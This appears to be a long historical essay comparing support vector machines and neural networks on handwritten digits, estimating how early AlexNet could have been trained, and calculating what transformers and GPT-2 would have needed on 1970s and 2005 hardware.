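A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel has two main settings, C and σ, and the user can try a grid of values for them. LeNet-5, the best-known digit reader from LeCun's group, required more choices. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes how it was trained. The step size was 0.0005 for the first two passes through the data, 0.0002 for the next three, 0.0001 for three more, 0.00005 for four and 0.00001 after that. Before each pass, the program estimated the curvature of the error from 500 examples to adjust the step for each weight. The designers also had to choose the number of layers,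 the filters in each layer and the range of the starting weights.

The same network may end up with a different error rate if it starts from different random weights. A poor result could therefore mean bad luck, bad settings or an unsuitable method. It could also mean a programming mistake, since, as Simard and colleagues note, faulty networks sometimes give reasonable results. They write that research had slowed because people thought training networks well required "arcane black magic". They suspect some of the special techniques arose only because computers were slow.

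Neural networks were also weaker in theory. In 1995 the Bell Labs group trained a multilayer perceptron with about 123,000 weights on 60,000 digits. With that many weights it could have memorised its examples, yet it misread only 1.6% of the test digits. LeCun, Jackel and colleagues called this "somewhat of a mystery" in *Learning Algorithms for Classification*. Vapnik's theory, by contrast, gave mathematical limits on the error to expect from support vector machines on new examples.

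Jackel and Vapnik, who both co-wrote the paper, made two bets about neural networks that year, each for a dinner. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a mathematical explanation of why large networks trained on large datasets did well, and he lost. According to *Support Vector Machines* (darktonystark), Vapnik bet that nobody would be using neural networks by 2005, and LeCun was the witness. Vapnik lost too. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) reports that companies were still using convolutional networks to read bank cheques, recognise handwriting on tablet computers and find faces in video.

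### The contest on handwritten digits

The 1995 comparison used MNIST, the same digits that later researchers trained their large perceptrons on. It measured computing requirements as well as errors, with all times converted to equivalent times on a Sparc 10 workstation.

| Method | Test error | Training time | Time to read one digit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 300 hidden units | 1.6% | 7 days | 0.1 s | 0.49 MB |
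| LeNet-4 | 1.1% | 14 days | 0.03 s | 0.07 MB |
| LeNet-5 | 0.9% | 20 days | 0.04 s | 0.24 MB |
| Support vector machine | 1.1% | 10 days | 2 s | 11 MB |

Using a support vector machine to read digits did not save computing power. It took about as long to train as the networks and 50 times as long as LeNet-5 to read a digit. It had to compare each new digit with about 25,000 stored ones. With 400 pixels per digit, this required about ten million multiplications, compared with about 340,000 for LeNet-5.

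The support vector machine impressed LeCun and colleagues because it performed well without built-in knowledge of images. It would have done equally well if somebody had scrambled the pixels of every image in the same way. Convolutional networks such as LeNet-5 rely on neighbouring pixels being related, and LeNet-5 was also trained on artificially distorted digits.

Advocates of support vector machines soon found ways to add such knowledge. Burges and Schölkopf trained a machine, made altered copies of its support vectors, such as digits shifted by a pixel, and trained again on the enlarged set. This lowered the error from 1.4% to 1.0% but doubled the computation needed to read a digit. Burges also found a way to replace the support vectors with a much smaller set. By LeCun's figures, this gave an error of 1.1% and cut the multiplications per digit from 14 million to 650,000, only about 60%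 more than LeNet-5 needed.

The lead then changed hands several times. LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists an error of 0.56% in 2002 for DeCoste and Schölkopf, who used straightened digits and shifts of up to two pixels. Other tables give 0.6% or 0.80% for their method, and the higher figure is probably a result from 1998. Simard and colleagues took the record back in 2003.

| Year | Method | Knowledge of pictures | Test error |
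|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Perceptron, 1,000 hidden units | None | 4.5% |
| 1998 | Support vector machine | None | 1.4% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Convolution | 0.95% |
| 1998 | LeNet-5 | Convolution, distorted digits | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Support vector machine | Altered copies of digits | 0.8% |
| 1998 | Three LeNet-4 networks combined | Convolution, distorted digits | 0.7% |
| 2002 | Support vector machine | Shifted copies, straightened digits | 0.56% |
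| 2003 | Perceptron, 800 hidden units | None | 1.6% |
| 2003 | Convolutional network | Convolution, elastic distortions | 0.4% |

Convolutional networks were never far behind at recognising digits and usually led. The large gap in 1998 was between support vector machines and plain perceptrons, the two methods that researchers could apply to any kind of data. By 2003 that gap had almost closed, mostly because faster hardware allowed longer training. A shortage of computing power had therefore made perceptrons look much worse than they were, at least on digits that had not been straightened first. But even a well-trained perceptron only roughly matched support vector machines, and Cireşan and colleagues needed a graphics card to train one that beat the specialised methods in 2010.

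### The cost of the kernel matrix

The training problem contains a value of K for every pair of examples, so n examples produce a table of n² values, called the kernel matrix. MNIST has 60,000 training examples, so its matrix has 3.6 billion entries and takes up about 14 GB at four bytes each, far more than the memory of a workstation in the 1990s. With 1.2 million examples, the matrix takes up about 5.8 TB.

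Joachims (1998), in *Making Large-Scale SVM Learning Practical*, warned that standard optimisation software quickly ran out of memory and time on large tasks. His program and others reduced the memory needed by solving small pieces of the problem in turn. Platt, in *Using Analytic QP and Sparseness to Speed Training of Support Vector Machines*, used the smallest possible pieces, adjusting only two weights at a time, which needs only simple algebra and suits an ordinary processor. On MNIST this was 1.7 times as fast as an earlier method, but the program still spent most of its time computing values of the kernel function K.

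The arithmetic grows with the square of the number of examples, whereas the arithmetic for one pass through the data with a network of fixed size grows only in proportion to that number. The rough comparison below assumes two operations per pixel for each matrix entry and includes only half the matrix, since K(u, v) = K(v, u). The first row uses LeCun's 1989 network, and the other two assume 20 passes with LeNet-5.

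| Examples | Pixels in each | Size of matrix | FLOP to compute it | FLOP to train the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,291 | 256 | 0.2 GB | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 60,000 | 784 | 14 GB | 2.8 × 10¹² | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 1.2 million | 784 | 5,800 GB | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.9 × 10¹³ |

The kernel matrix for the 1989 zip-code digits takes about a fifth as much computation as training the network. For MNIST the two take about the same amount, which fits the similar training times measured in 1995. With 1.2 million examples, the matrix takes 23 times as much computation as the network. These figures are rough, because a good program skips some entries and computes others more than once, and a larger dataset may need a larger network.

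Selective sampling can also slow the quadratic growth. Loosli, Canu and Bottou (2007), in *Training Invariant Support Vector Machines using Selective Sampling*, trained a support vector machine on 8 million digits with a single processor. Its error was 0.67%, about the same as that of Simard and colleagues' perceptron with elastic distortions. Support vector machines could therefore be trained on large datasets, but even with 8 million examples, this one had a higher error than the best convolutional networks.

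### The case against template matching

Bengio and LeCun argued in 2007 that computing demands were only part of the problem. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel compares each new picture as a whole with stored pictures, so they called such machines "souped-up template matchers". Two copies of the letter U a few pixels apart can differ in more pixels than a U and an O in the same place. The machine therefore needs stored examples of a U in many positions for each size, slant and style of writing.

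In one example, a pattern of 5 by 5 pixels can appear at any of D places in a blank picture of a million pixels. A template matcher needs a whole-picture template for each place, which takes 1,000,000 × D operations. A detector that looks at only 25 pixels at a time needs 25 × D. With two independent patterns, the template matcher needs a template for every combination of places. If D is 1,000, it performs 10¹² operations, compared with 50,000 for two sets of small detectors. No plausible improvement in 1990s hardware would have made up for this 20-million-fold difference.

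Some researchers thought Gaussian kernel machines were all they needed, because mathematicians had proved that these machines can approximate any function. Bengio and LeCun replied that the proofs put no limit on the number of stored examples, or support vectors. One example is parity, which extends "exclusive or" to more inputs and is determined by whether the number of 1s is odd or even. For parity with d inputs, a machine with Gaussians of equal width centred on possible inputs needs at least 2^(d−1) support vectors, or 524,288 for 20 inputs. If training could also move the centres, 21 Gaussians would be enough. However, this result only concerns what a machine can represent, and backpropagation might not find the compact solution.

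Their experiments are more convincing. LeCun's group had photographed 50 toys, such as animals, cars and aeroplanes, from many angles and in different lighting. They used half the toys for training and half for testing. In the harder version, the toys were slightly displaced and appeared against cluttered backgrounds. It had 291,600 pairs of training pictures in six categories, including one for pictures with no toy. The times below are for a 1 GHz processor.

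| Method | Test error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine on pixels | 43.3% | 10,944 minutes |
| Convolutional network, 1 pass | 16.4% | 420 minutes |
| Convolutional network, 5 passes | 7.5% | 2,100 minutes |
| Convolutional network, 14 passes | 7.2% | 5,880 minutes |
| Support vector machine on the network's features | 5.9% | 330 minutes more |

After one pass, the network made fewer than half as many errors as the support vector machine and used a twenty-sixth of the computation. The gap was smaller on an easier set with plain backgrounds, where the support vector machine had an error rate of 11.6% and the network about 6%.

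LeCun had a stake in convolutional networks, and the comparison puts the support vector machine at a disadvantage because it received raw pixels. People usually designed features by hand and gave those to the machine instead. Bengio and LeCun called this approach "defeatism" because somebody has to design new features for every task, but they accepted that it often gave quick results and needed few labelled examples. The last row of the table suggests that the widest-margin method was sound, since it did best of all when given features that a network had learned.

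### Slow computers or unsuitable problems

One explanation for why support vector machines displaced neural networks is that computing power was scarce. Trying LeNet-5 with five step sizes and two sets of starting weights would have taken 200 days on a Sparc 10. With faster machines, researchers could have tuned the networks' many settings more easily and learned earlier how much they could gain by training for longer.

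But a support vector machine took ten days per attempt on the same data, and people had to try several values of C and σ. Convolutional networks matched support vector machines on digits and ran far faster, yet they did not become popular, which Simard and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of programming them. They were also of little use for data that wasn't arranged like an image. For most other problems, the choice was between a support vector machine and a perceptron that was harder to train and usually no more accurate. Adding layers to the perceptron rarely helped, as Bengio and LeCun acknowledge.

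The standard tests also made it hard to see what convolutional networks could do. The Bell Labs group's first collection had 1,200 digits written by twelve friends of the researchers, and several programs soon got more than 99% of them right. MNIST was harder, but its makers had centred every digit and scaled it to the same size, which removed much of the variation that template matchers handle badly. LeCun remarked in 1998 that the value of tolerating noise and distortion is not obvious from such a test.

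A laboratory in 1998 had most of what the toy experiment needed. LeCun's group trained LeNet-5 that year on a 200 MHz processor. If speed is roughly proportional to clock rate, the network with an error of 7.5% would have taken about a week on that machine, and the support vector machine about 38 days. The pictures were of 50 toys, taken with a pair of cameras, so collecting them didn't depend on the web. This suggests that researchers in the late 1990s could have found a task where convolutional networks won by a wide margin, and that they mainly lacked a suitable set of pictures and a reason to collect it.

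Computing power mattered more for how far the advantage of neural networks could grow. In 1995 LeCun and colleagues predicted that this advantage would become "more striking" as training databases grew, and it did on ImageNet in 2012. Larger databases required faster computers, but a researcher in 1995 with a faster computer and the same 60,000 handwritten digits would have had much less reason to prefer a neural network.

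## Whether the 2012 AlexNet result could have come years earlier

ImageNet gave researchers a large set of varied, labelled photographs in 2009. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and many people date the deep learning era from that win. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the network in enough detail to estimate how much sooner somebody could have built it.

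AlexNet takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels and sorts it into one of 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers, followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit in the previous layer. Its 60 million weights are a thousand times as many as LeCun's LeNet-5 had in 1998. Krizhevsky trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two GTX 580 graphics cards in a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house. Each run took five to six days.

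The 2012 ImageNet contest allowed five guesses per picture and counted an error if none was right. The official results list AlexNet's error rate as 15.3% and the runner-up's as 26.2%. The 15.3% entry was trained on extra pictures, so the fairer figure to compare is the 16.4% the team got using only the supplied ones. The file names suggest that both AlexNet entries combined several networks, but a single network got 17.0% on the test pictures from the 2010 contest.

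### The age of the parts

Most of AlexNet's parts were old. Schmidhuber (2013), in *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013*, calls the best image networks of the time "combinations of two ancient concepts", meaning backpropagation and convolution. The table gives a date for each part and what Krizhevsky and colleagues report about doing without it. Percentages are points of top-five error, except where marked.

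| Part | Available from | Cost of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1970, widely known from 1986 | Not tested |
| Convolution trained by backpropagation | 1989 | Worse results if any one convolutional layer is missing |
| Shifted and mirrored pictures | 1990s | Substantial memorising, so a much smaller network |
| Altered colours | 2012 | More than 1 point with one guess |
| CUDA, for programming GPUs | 2007 | Not tested |
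| ImageNet | 2009 | Not tested |
| Rectified linear units | 2010 | About six times as many training steps, in a smaller network |
| Dropout | 2012 | Substantial memorising, but half the training steps |
| Normalising each unit's output against its neighbours | 2012, similar methods from 2009 | 1.2 points |
| Overlapping pooling regions | 2012 | 0.3 points |
| Second graphics card, allowing twice as many filters | – | 1.2 points |

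Pooling condenses the outputs from a small area of the picture into one number. The last three items in the table add up to 2.7 points, and AlexNet beat the runner-up by 9.8 points. If the effects are additive, a cruder network with half as many filters would still have won by about seven points.

Training on shifted and mirrored pictures mattered more. The program cut a random 224 by 224 pixel patch from each 256 by 256 picture and sometimes mirrored it, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. The computer's ordinary processor prepared these while the graphics cards were training the network, so they added no training time. LeCun's group had trained on distorted digits in the 1990s, so researchers did not have to wait for this idea.

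The rectified linear unit is simple enough that researchers could have programmed it in 1989. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet without this unit. If training had been six times slower without it, each run would have taken about a month.

Dropout is the part of AlexNet that an earlier group would have found hardest to do without, because it was new in 2012 and the network memorised too much of its training set without it. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", the paper that introduced AlexNet, gives no error rate for the network without dropout. An earlier group could have used a smaller network or stopped training sooner, probably with a worse result, but the paper doesn't show whether this would have eliminated AlexNet's whole lead over its competitors.

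### What the training run would have taken on older machines

Each GTX 580 has a peak speed of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so in five and a half days two of them can do at most

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 5.5 × 86,400 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The training itself needed less. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the number of connections as 630 million in the slides for their contest talk. At six operations per connection, for 90 passes through the pictures, that makes

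6 × 630,000,000 × 1,200,000 × 90 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, from Dive into Deep Learning, assumes a billion connections and gets 6.5 × 10¹⁷. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ lies between the two. The program therefore ran at between a quarter and a little under half of the cards' peak speed.

LeCun's workstation did about 250,000 useful operations per second when it trained the digit reader in 1989. At that speed, the 4.1 × 10¹⁷ operations needed to train AlexNet would have taken a little over 50,000 years. Dividing the cards' full capacity by the workstation's speed gives about 190,000 years, but that figure is too high because it compares the cards' peak speed with the workstation's actual speed.

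Supercomputers look far more promising. The fastest ones reached 10¹² FLOP/s in the late 1990s, and at that speed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP takes about 17 days. On BlueGene/L, the fastest computer in the world in late 2004, it takes about six hours.

These times are based on the generous assumption that the supercomputer would have reached the same share of its peak speed as the graphics cards did. AlexNet's weights change after every 128 pictures, or about 840,000 times in a run, so BlueGene/L would have had about 25 milliseconds for each change. With thousands of processors and only 128 pictures, many processors would have had to work on the same picture and keep exchanging results. If each processor held a full copy of the weights, it would have had to receive 240 MB of corrections every 25 milliseconds, or nearly 10 GB per second, far more than the links between processors could carry. Giving each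 processor only some of the weights, as Krizhevsky did with his two cards, reduces this traffic but doesn't eliminate it. If the machine of the late 1990s had managed only 5% of its peak, the run would have taken about three months instead of 17 days.

One run would not have been enough, either. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, writes that Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the network and retraining it. A year allows up to 66 runs of five and a half days each. On the late-1990s supercomputer, even at 17 days per run, 66 runs would have taken three years of the whole machine's time. BlueGene/L was built for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Moravec told Hanson that AI researchers rarely had access to such machines.

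By 2012 a rich company could train a network on this scale without graphics cards. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) reports that Google trained its cat-recognising network, which had a billion connections, on 10 million unlabelled pictures in three days, using 1,000 computers.

### Neural networks on graphics cards, 2005 to 2011

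Researchers tried using graphics cards for machine learning well before there was convenient software for it. A patent application by Steinkraus and colleagues at Microsoft dates their version of the idea to December 2003. The cards could then do little except draw, so Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), had to express each calculation as a drawing task. They represented a table of numbers as a rectangle on an imaginary screen and did the arithmetic with the small program that normally worked out the colour of each pixel.

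An Nvidia card trained a perceptron with 1,000 hidden units on handwritten digits 3.3 times as fast as a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processor. But using Intel's own mathematics library made the processor 2.2 times as fast, so the card was only 1.5 times as fast as well-written ordinary code. An ATI card was seven times as fast, but it rounded numbers so coarsely that the trained network made about twice as many errors.

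Judging by the number of digits it processed per second, the Nvidia card did about 1.4 × 10⁹ useful operations per second. At that rate, training AlexNet would have taken about nine years. A hundred cards at $500 each could in principle have finished in five weeks, but they returned results to the main computer so slowly that in practice they would have spent much of their time waiting. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues that even if the data had existed earlier, a lack of computing power would have kept neural networks from reaching their current performance. That seems right for a university group in 2005.

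The following year, *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* reported that a convolutional network ran 3.1 to 4.1 times faster on a graphics card. Rewriting the program had already made it 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary processor, so the card again added little.

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers write code for its graphics cards in a version of C. The cards were improving quickly, but few people used CUDA. According to Understanding AI, downloads peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years.

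In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used a GTX 280 card to pre-train a network on unlabelled pictures. The network had 100 million weights, more than AlexNet, while comparable networks in earlier papers had between 1.6 and 3.8 million. The card cut the training time from several weeks to about a day, and on large networks it was up to 70 times as fast as a dual-core processor. (*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* gives 5 to 15 times as the initial gain from GPUs, but Raina et al. report that range for a different method, sparse coding.) A single desktop computer could therefore train a network of AlexNet's size three years before AlexNet, though this one learned to model small patches of photographs and did not name what was in them.

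In December 2009, Scherer and Behnke came closer still in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors*. They wrote that nobody knew whether convolutional networks could recognise objects in high-resolution photographs, because training would take weeks on ordinary processors. One of their largest test networks, for 512 by 512 pixel pictures, needed 34.1 milliseconds per picture on a GTX 285 graphics card and 3.75 seconds on one CPU core. At those speeds, 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures would take 43 days on the card and nearly 13 years on the core.

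They also had two desktop computers with eight cards each. AlexNet needed about 2 GB of memory on each of its two cards, and a GTX 285 had only 1 GB, but eight had enough combined. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues found in *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2011) that their program ran two to three times as fast on a GTX 480 as on a GTX 285, and the GTX 580 was slightly faster again. If dividing the work among the cards had not slowed it down, one of the eight-card desktops could have trained AlexNet in three to five days. Even at half that efficiency, a run would have taken little more than a week. A few months after ImageNet came out, Scherer and Behnke said that they planned to use several cards at once on high-resolution photographs.

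Lack of hardware is even less likely to have held back Cireşan and colleagues. They first published their results in January 2011, in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. Their computer had two GTX 580 cards, the model that Krizhevsky used, and two GTX 480s. Their convolutional networks set records on digits, on the photographs of toys and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten categories, without rectified linear units or dropout. One of their systems then won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error of 0.56%, against 1.19% for people. The best method without a neural network made six times as many errors as theirs, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). Schmidhuber, who led the group, also writes in the survey that such networks are not a breakthrough in the scientific sense.

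The group did not try ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and one pass through AlexNet's training set covers about 1,200 times as many pixels as one pass through CIFAR-10's. Hsu thinks the group's victories did not change computer vision because the datasets were small. But Sevilla and colleagues date the field's switch to deep learning to between 2009 and early 2012, partly because of these victories and partly because speech researchers had already begun to switch.

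### Whether the pictures could have come sooner

Fei-Fei Li began ImageNet in 2007 and at first planned to pay students at Princeton to check pictures found by Google's image search. She and her student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Using Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut the time to two years.

But ImageNet has about 14 million pictures, and AlexNet trained on 1.2 million. If the 18 years refers to the full collection, the students could have labelled enough for AlexNet in about a year and a half. Li had earlier checked the 9,000 pictures in the Caltech 101 collection herself in a few months. At that pace, thirty people could check 1.2 million pictures in about a year. Storage was no obstacle, since the compressed pictures take up only 27 GB.

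A determined group with money for thirty assistants could therefore have had a usable collection a few years before 2009, provided that the web already held enough photographs. Image search opened in 2001, so a collection seems possible around 2004 but not in 1995. In those years the field mainly lacked a reason to build one. Understanding AI quotes Li as saying that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data", and a mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea too far. The mentor had a point given the methods most researchers were using, because support vector machines gained little from ImageNet in 2010 and 2011.

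### What the hardware allowed and what people would pay for

Krizhevsky and colleagues write that the memory on their graphics cards and the time they were willing to wait limited the size of AlexNet. They trained it on about $600 worth of cards. Epoch AI used a simulation to estimate the largest training run possible in 2012 with the same model of card, ignoring cost. The estimate was 10²⁶ FLOP over three months, some 200 million times what AlexNet took and enough to train a model as big as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The run would have needed 16 million cards, costing around $5 billion.

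Some of the simulation's inputs, such as the delays between cards, are guesses. The price covers only the cards, and no laboratory had enough data or a suitable network design for a run of that size. But a research agency might have approved a smaller budget of a million dollars, which would have bought about 3,300 cards. In three months, those cards could have supplied roughly 27,000 times as much compute as one AlexNet run.

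Nobody spent that money because nobody had shown that a larger network would be worth it. Dynomight gives a similar explanation for why language models came late. Software was a more immediate limit. Krizhevsky had to write his own code to divide the network between two cards, and no one had code to divide it among thousands. So the compute researchers used in 2012 is a poor guide to how much they could have had, and the same was probably true for several years before.

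### The earliest plausible date

The answer depends on what one allows to change. Each row of this table also includes the changes in the rows above it.

| What changes | Earliest plausible date | Hardware for one run |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody tries a large convolutional network as soon as ImageNet is out | 2010 | Eight GTX 285 cards, a week or two |
| Somebody also pays for labelled photographs a few years sooner | 2008 | Several GTX 280 cards, a few weeks |
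| A government also lends a leading supercomputer for a year or more | About 2005 | BlueGene/L, days |

The case for 2010 is strong. The graphics cards, CUDA and the training images were all available, and at least one group had enough cards in a single desktop. That group might have had to use the older S-shaped activation function and leave out dropout. Using the older function makes training take about six times as long, and leaving out dropout cuts the time by about half. Together these changes would have tripled the training time, to between ten days and two weeks if the work divided perfectly among the cards. A group could have made a couple of dozen attempts in a year. AlexNet won by almost ten percentage points, so a network could have been a good deal worse and still have come first.

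One argument that 2012 was about as early as possible is that fast graphics cards alone did not make networks work well. On an easy version of the toy photographs, Scherer and Behnke's network had an error of 8.6%, worse than the roughly 6% that LeCun's group had reported years before on much slower machines. They also could not choose good step sizes for each layer by hand. Just over a year later, Cireşan and colleagues got 2.53% on the same pictures, mostly by shifting them slightly and filtering them for contrast. Groups were still learning how to train these networks in 2010, and a first attempt on ImageNet without dropout might have overfitted and ranked in the middle of the entries, which could have put people off the approach for years.

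This is a good reason to doubt that a first attempt in 2010 would have matched AlexNet's 16.4%, but a weaker reason to doubt that somebody could have won the 2011 contest. By January 2011, Cireşan and colleagues had the graphics cards, a fast program and record results. With their type of unit and no dropout, they could have trained a network of AlexNet's size in about 16 days on their two GTX 580s, so a win that year needed little more than a decision to try.

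Getting a result like AlexNet's before 2009 would have required more people to act on a hunch. For 2008, somebody would have had to start paying for labels by about 2006, when CUDA did not exist and graphics cards offered only a small advantage. For 2005, a weapons laboratory would have had to devote much of its best computer to a method that most machine learning researchers had abandoned. Either could have happened, but those people would have needed to know in advance roughly what AlexNet later showed.

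Compute was probably the binding constraint on the AlexNet result until about 2008 for a university group with an ordinary budget. Even with a better dataset in 2005, training would have taken such a group nine years. From 2009, it could have bought enough compute for a few thousand dollars, and having someone willing to train a large convolutional network on ImageNet would have helped more than additional compute.

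## What later methods could have done on older computers

AlexNet would have run on graphics cards from 2009, and some newer methods would have run on far older machines. In *ATTN/11* (2026), dbrll describes training a transformer on a PDP-11/34A minicomputer from the 1970s. But such methods would show that the field mainly lacked ideas only if they achieved something useful with very little compute.

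### A transformer on a minicomputer

A transformer relies on self-attention. For each position in a sequence, it scores how relevant every position is and mixes their contents in proportion to the scores. dbrll's version has one layer and 1,216 weights, and fits in 32 KB of memory. It learned to reverse sequences of eight digits. Training took 350 steps and five and a half minutes, and the network then got all ten test sequences right.

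An earlier Fortran version would have needed about six and a half hours on a PDP-11, and perhaps a week on an IBM 1130 from 1965. dbrll rewrote it in assembly language, replaced floating-point arithmetic with whole numbers, looked up exponentials in a table and set a separate step size for each part of the network. These changes made training about 70 times faster without a faster machine, although dbrll first checked the arithmetic on a modern computer.

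So the algorithm runs on 1970s hardware, but it probably would have been of little use then. A few lines of ordinary code can reverse digits, and even a single-layer perceptron can learn to. If the perceptron has ten inputs for each of the eight positions, one per possible digit, and 80 outputs arranged the same way, each output only has to copy one input. This takes 6,400 weights, about five times as many as the transformer, but it uses only ideas that Rosenblatt had. Transformers do much better than older networks on long passages of text, but a model large enough for that would not fit in 32 KB.

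### GPT-2 on the fastest computer of 2005

Supercomputers had far more room. dynomight puts the training compute of GPT-2, the language model from 2019, at 10²¹ FLOP. BlueGene/L ran at 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s by November 2005, so training would have taken

10²¹ ÷ (2.8 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3.6 million seconds, or 41 days.

That speed comes from Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. The machine's theoretical peak was 3.67 × 10¹⁴ operations per second (TOP500, 2006). Most programs run more slowly than Linpack. A materials simulation on BlueGene/L reached 2.07 × 10¹⁴, which NNSA (2006), the US nuclear weapons agency whose laboratory housed the machine, announced as a world record for a scientific application.

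| Speed assumed | FLOP/s | Time to train GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical peak | 3.67 × 10¹⁴ | 32 days |
| Linpack | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 41 days |
| Record scientific application | 2.07 × 10¹⁴ | 56 days |
| 20% of peak | 7.3 × 10¹³ | 5 months |
| 5% of peak | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 21 months |

Twenty per cent seems a fair guess for a program that has to coordinate 131,072 processor cores. The figure of 10²¹ is also uncertain. dynomight chose it from four estimates ranging from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹. One of them assumes that OpenAI used 256 of Google's TPU chips for two days. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying that OpenAI used 32 chips for seven days, which is less than half as much chip time, so the true figure may be nearer the low end.

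Later training methods would have shortened the run. Karpathy can now beat GPT-2's score on a set of standard tests for about $73, against roughly $43,000 in 2019. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) roughly splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better training text. By this estimate, a laboratory in 2005 with today's learning methods but text like GPT-2's would have needed about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a month on BlueGene/L at 20% of peak.

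Training GPT-2 on older computers would also have required enough text. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB from some 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The web had that much text by 2006, when Google released counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web pages, roughly a hundred times as much text as GPT-2 learned from. However, a reader of dynomight's essay doubts that anyone could have collected GPT-2's training text in 2005, the year Reddit started.

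Ensuring quality would have been harder, because without Reddit's votes somebody would have needed another way to separate good pages from junk. Newspapers, Wikipedia and pages that many other sites linked to might have been good enough. Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports experiments that combined model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest text reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold compared with a collection like GPT-2's, whereas the newest model design reduced it 3.7-fold. A carelessly chosen collection in 2005 could have increased the compute needed by a similar factor.

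A search company could probably have gathered 40 GB of decent text in 2005, but BlueGene/L belonged to the weapons laboratory. Epoch AI's *Training cluster size* puts the training compute for Google's largest language model of 2007 at 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, spread over 1,500 machines. BlueGene/L could have done that much arithmetic in about an hour and a half. Google's model counted word sequences, which takes a lot of text and memory but little arithmetic, so its builders had no obvious use for a machine like BlueGene/L.

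### What an idea is worth on a small machine

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best measurements of how the value of later methods depends on scale. In a paper first released in November 2025 and since revised, they treat compute-equivalent gain as a function f of compute. If an old method reaches some level of performance with compute C, the new method reaches it with C ÷ f(C). For a scale-dependent improvement, f(C) grows with C.

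Researchers began with a transformer of 3.6 million weights and replaced its newer parts with older ones, one at a time. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss (how badly it predicts the next piece of text).

| Newer part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's main step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW step sizes | 1.67 |
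| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for reducing the step size | under 1.05 |

Together, the changes, including the one from LSTM to transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part does worse in a new network than in an old one, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. They then multiplied the 7.9 by published estimates for three things they did not test: 2 for networks that use only some of their parts on each word, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into units. This gave a small-scale total of about 76. Yet an earlier study of published language models, by Ho and colleagues (2024), estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

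Most of the missing gain, according to Gundlach and colleagues, appears only at large scale. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that loss, measured above a floor of 1.9, falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for the LSTM and C^−0.093 for the transformer. Setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28.

The transformer's advantage therefore nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, which is why it grows from 7.9 times to 29 times when the target loss is harder to reach.

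The other scale-dependent change concerned how to divide compute between a larger network and more text. A rule from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, favoured size too much, and the Chinchilla rule corrected it in 2022. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, where the trend across notable models stood in 2023 (the very largest models used far more), the extrapolated gains are 352 for the transformer, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else, about 3,360 altogether. Since the gains multiply, one compares their shares on a logarithmic scale:

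log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 3.11 ÷ 3.53 ≈ 88%.

Two ideas therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, and neither would have helped much on a small machine. Extending the fitted curves down to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, where the pre-2010 trend ends, gives the transformer slightly more than a twofold advantage over the LSTM, equivalent to between two and three years of Moore's law. At around 10¹³ FLOP the advantage disappears. These figures are rough because the fits begin at 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 10²¹ FLOP, which would have required a machine like BlueGene/L, the same formula gives more than a hundredfold advantage.

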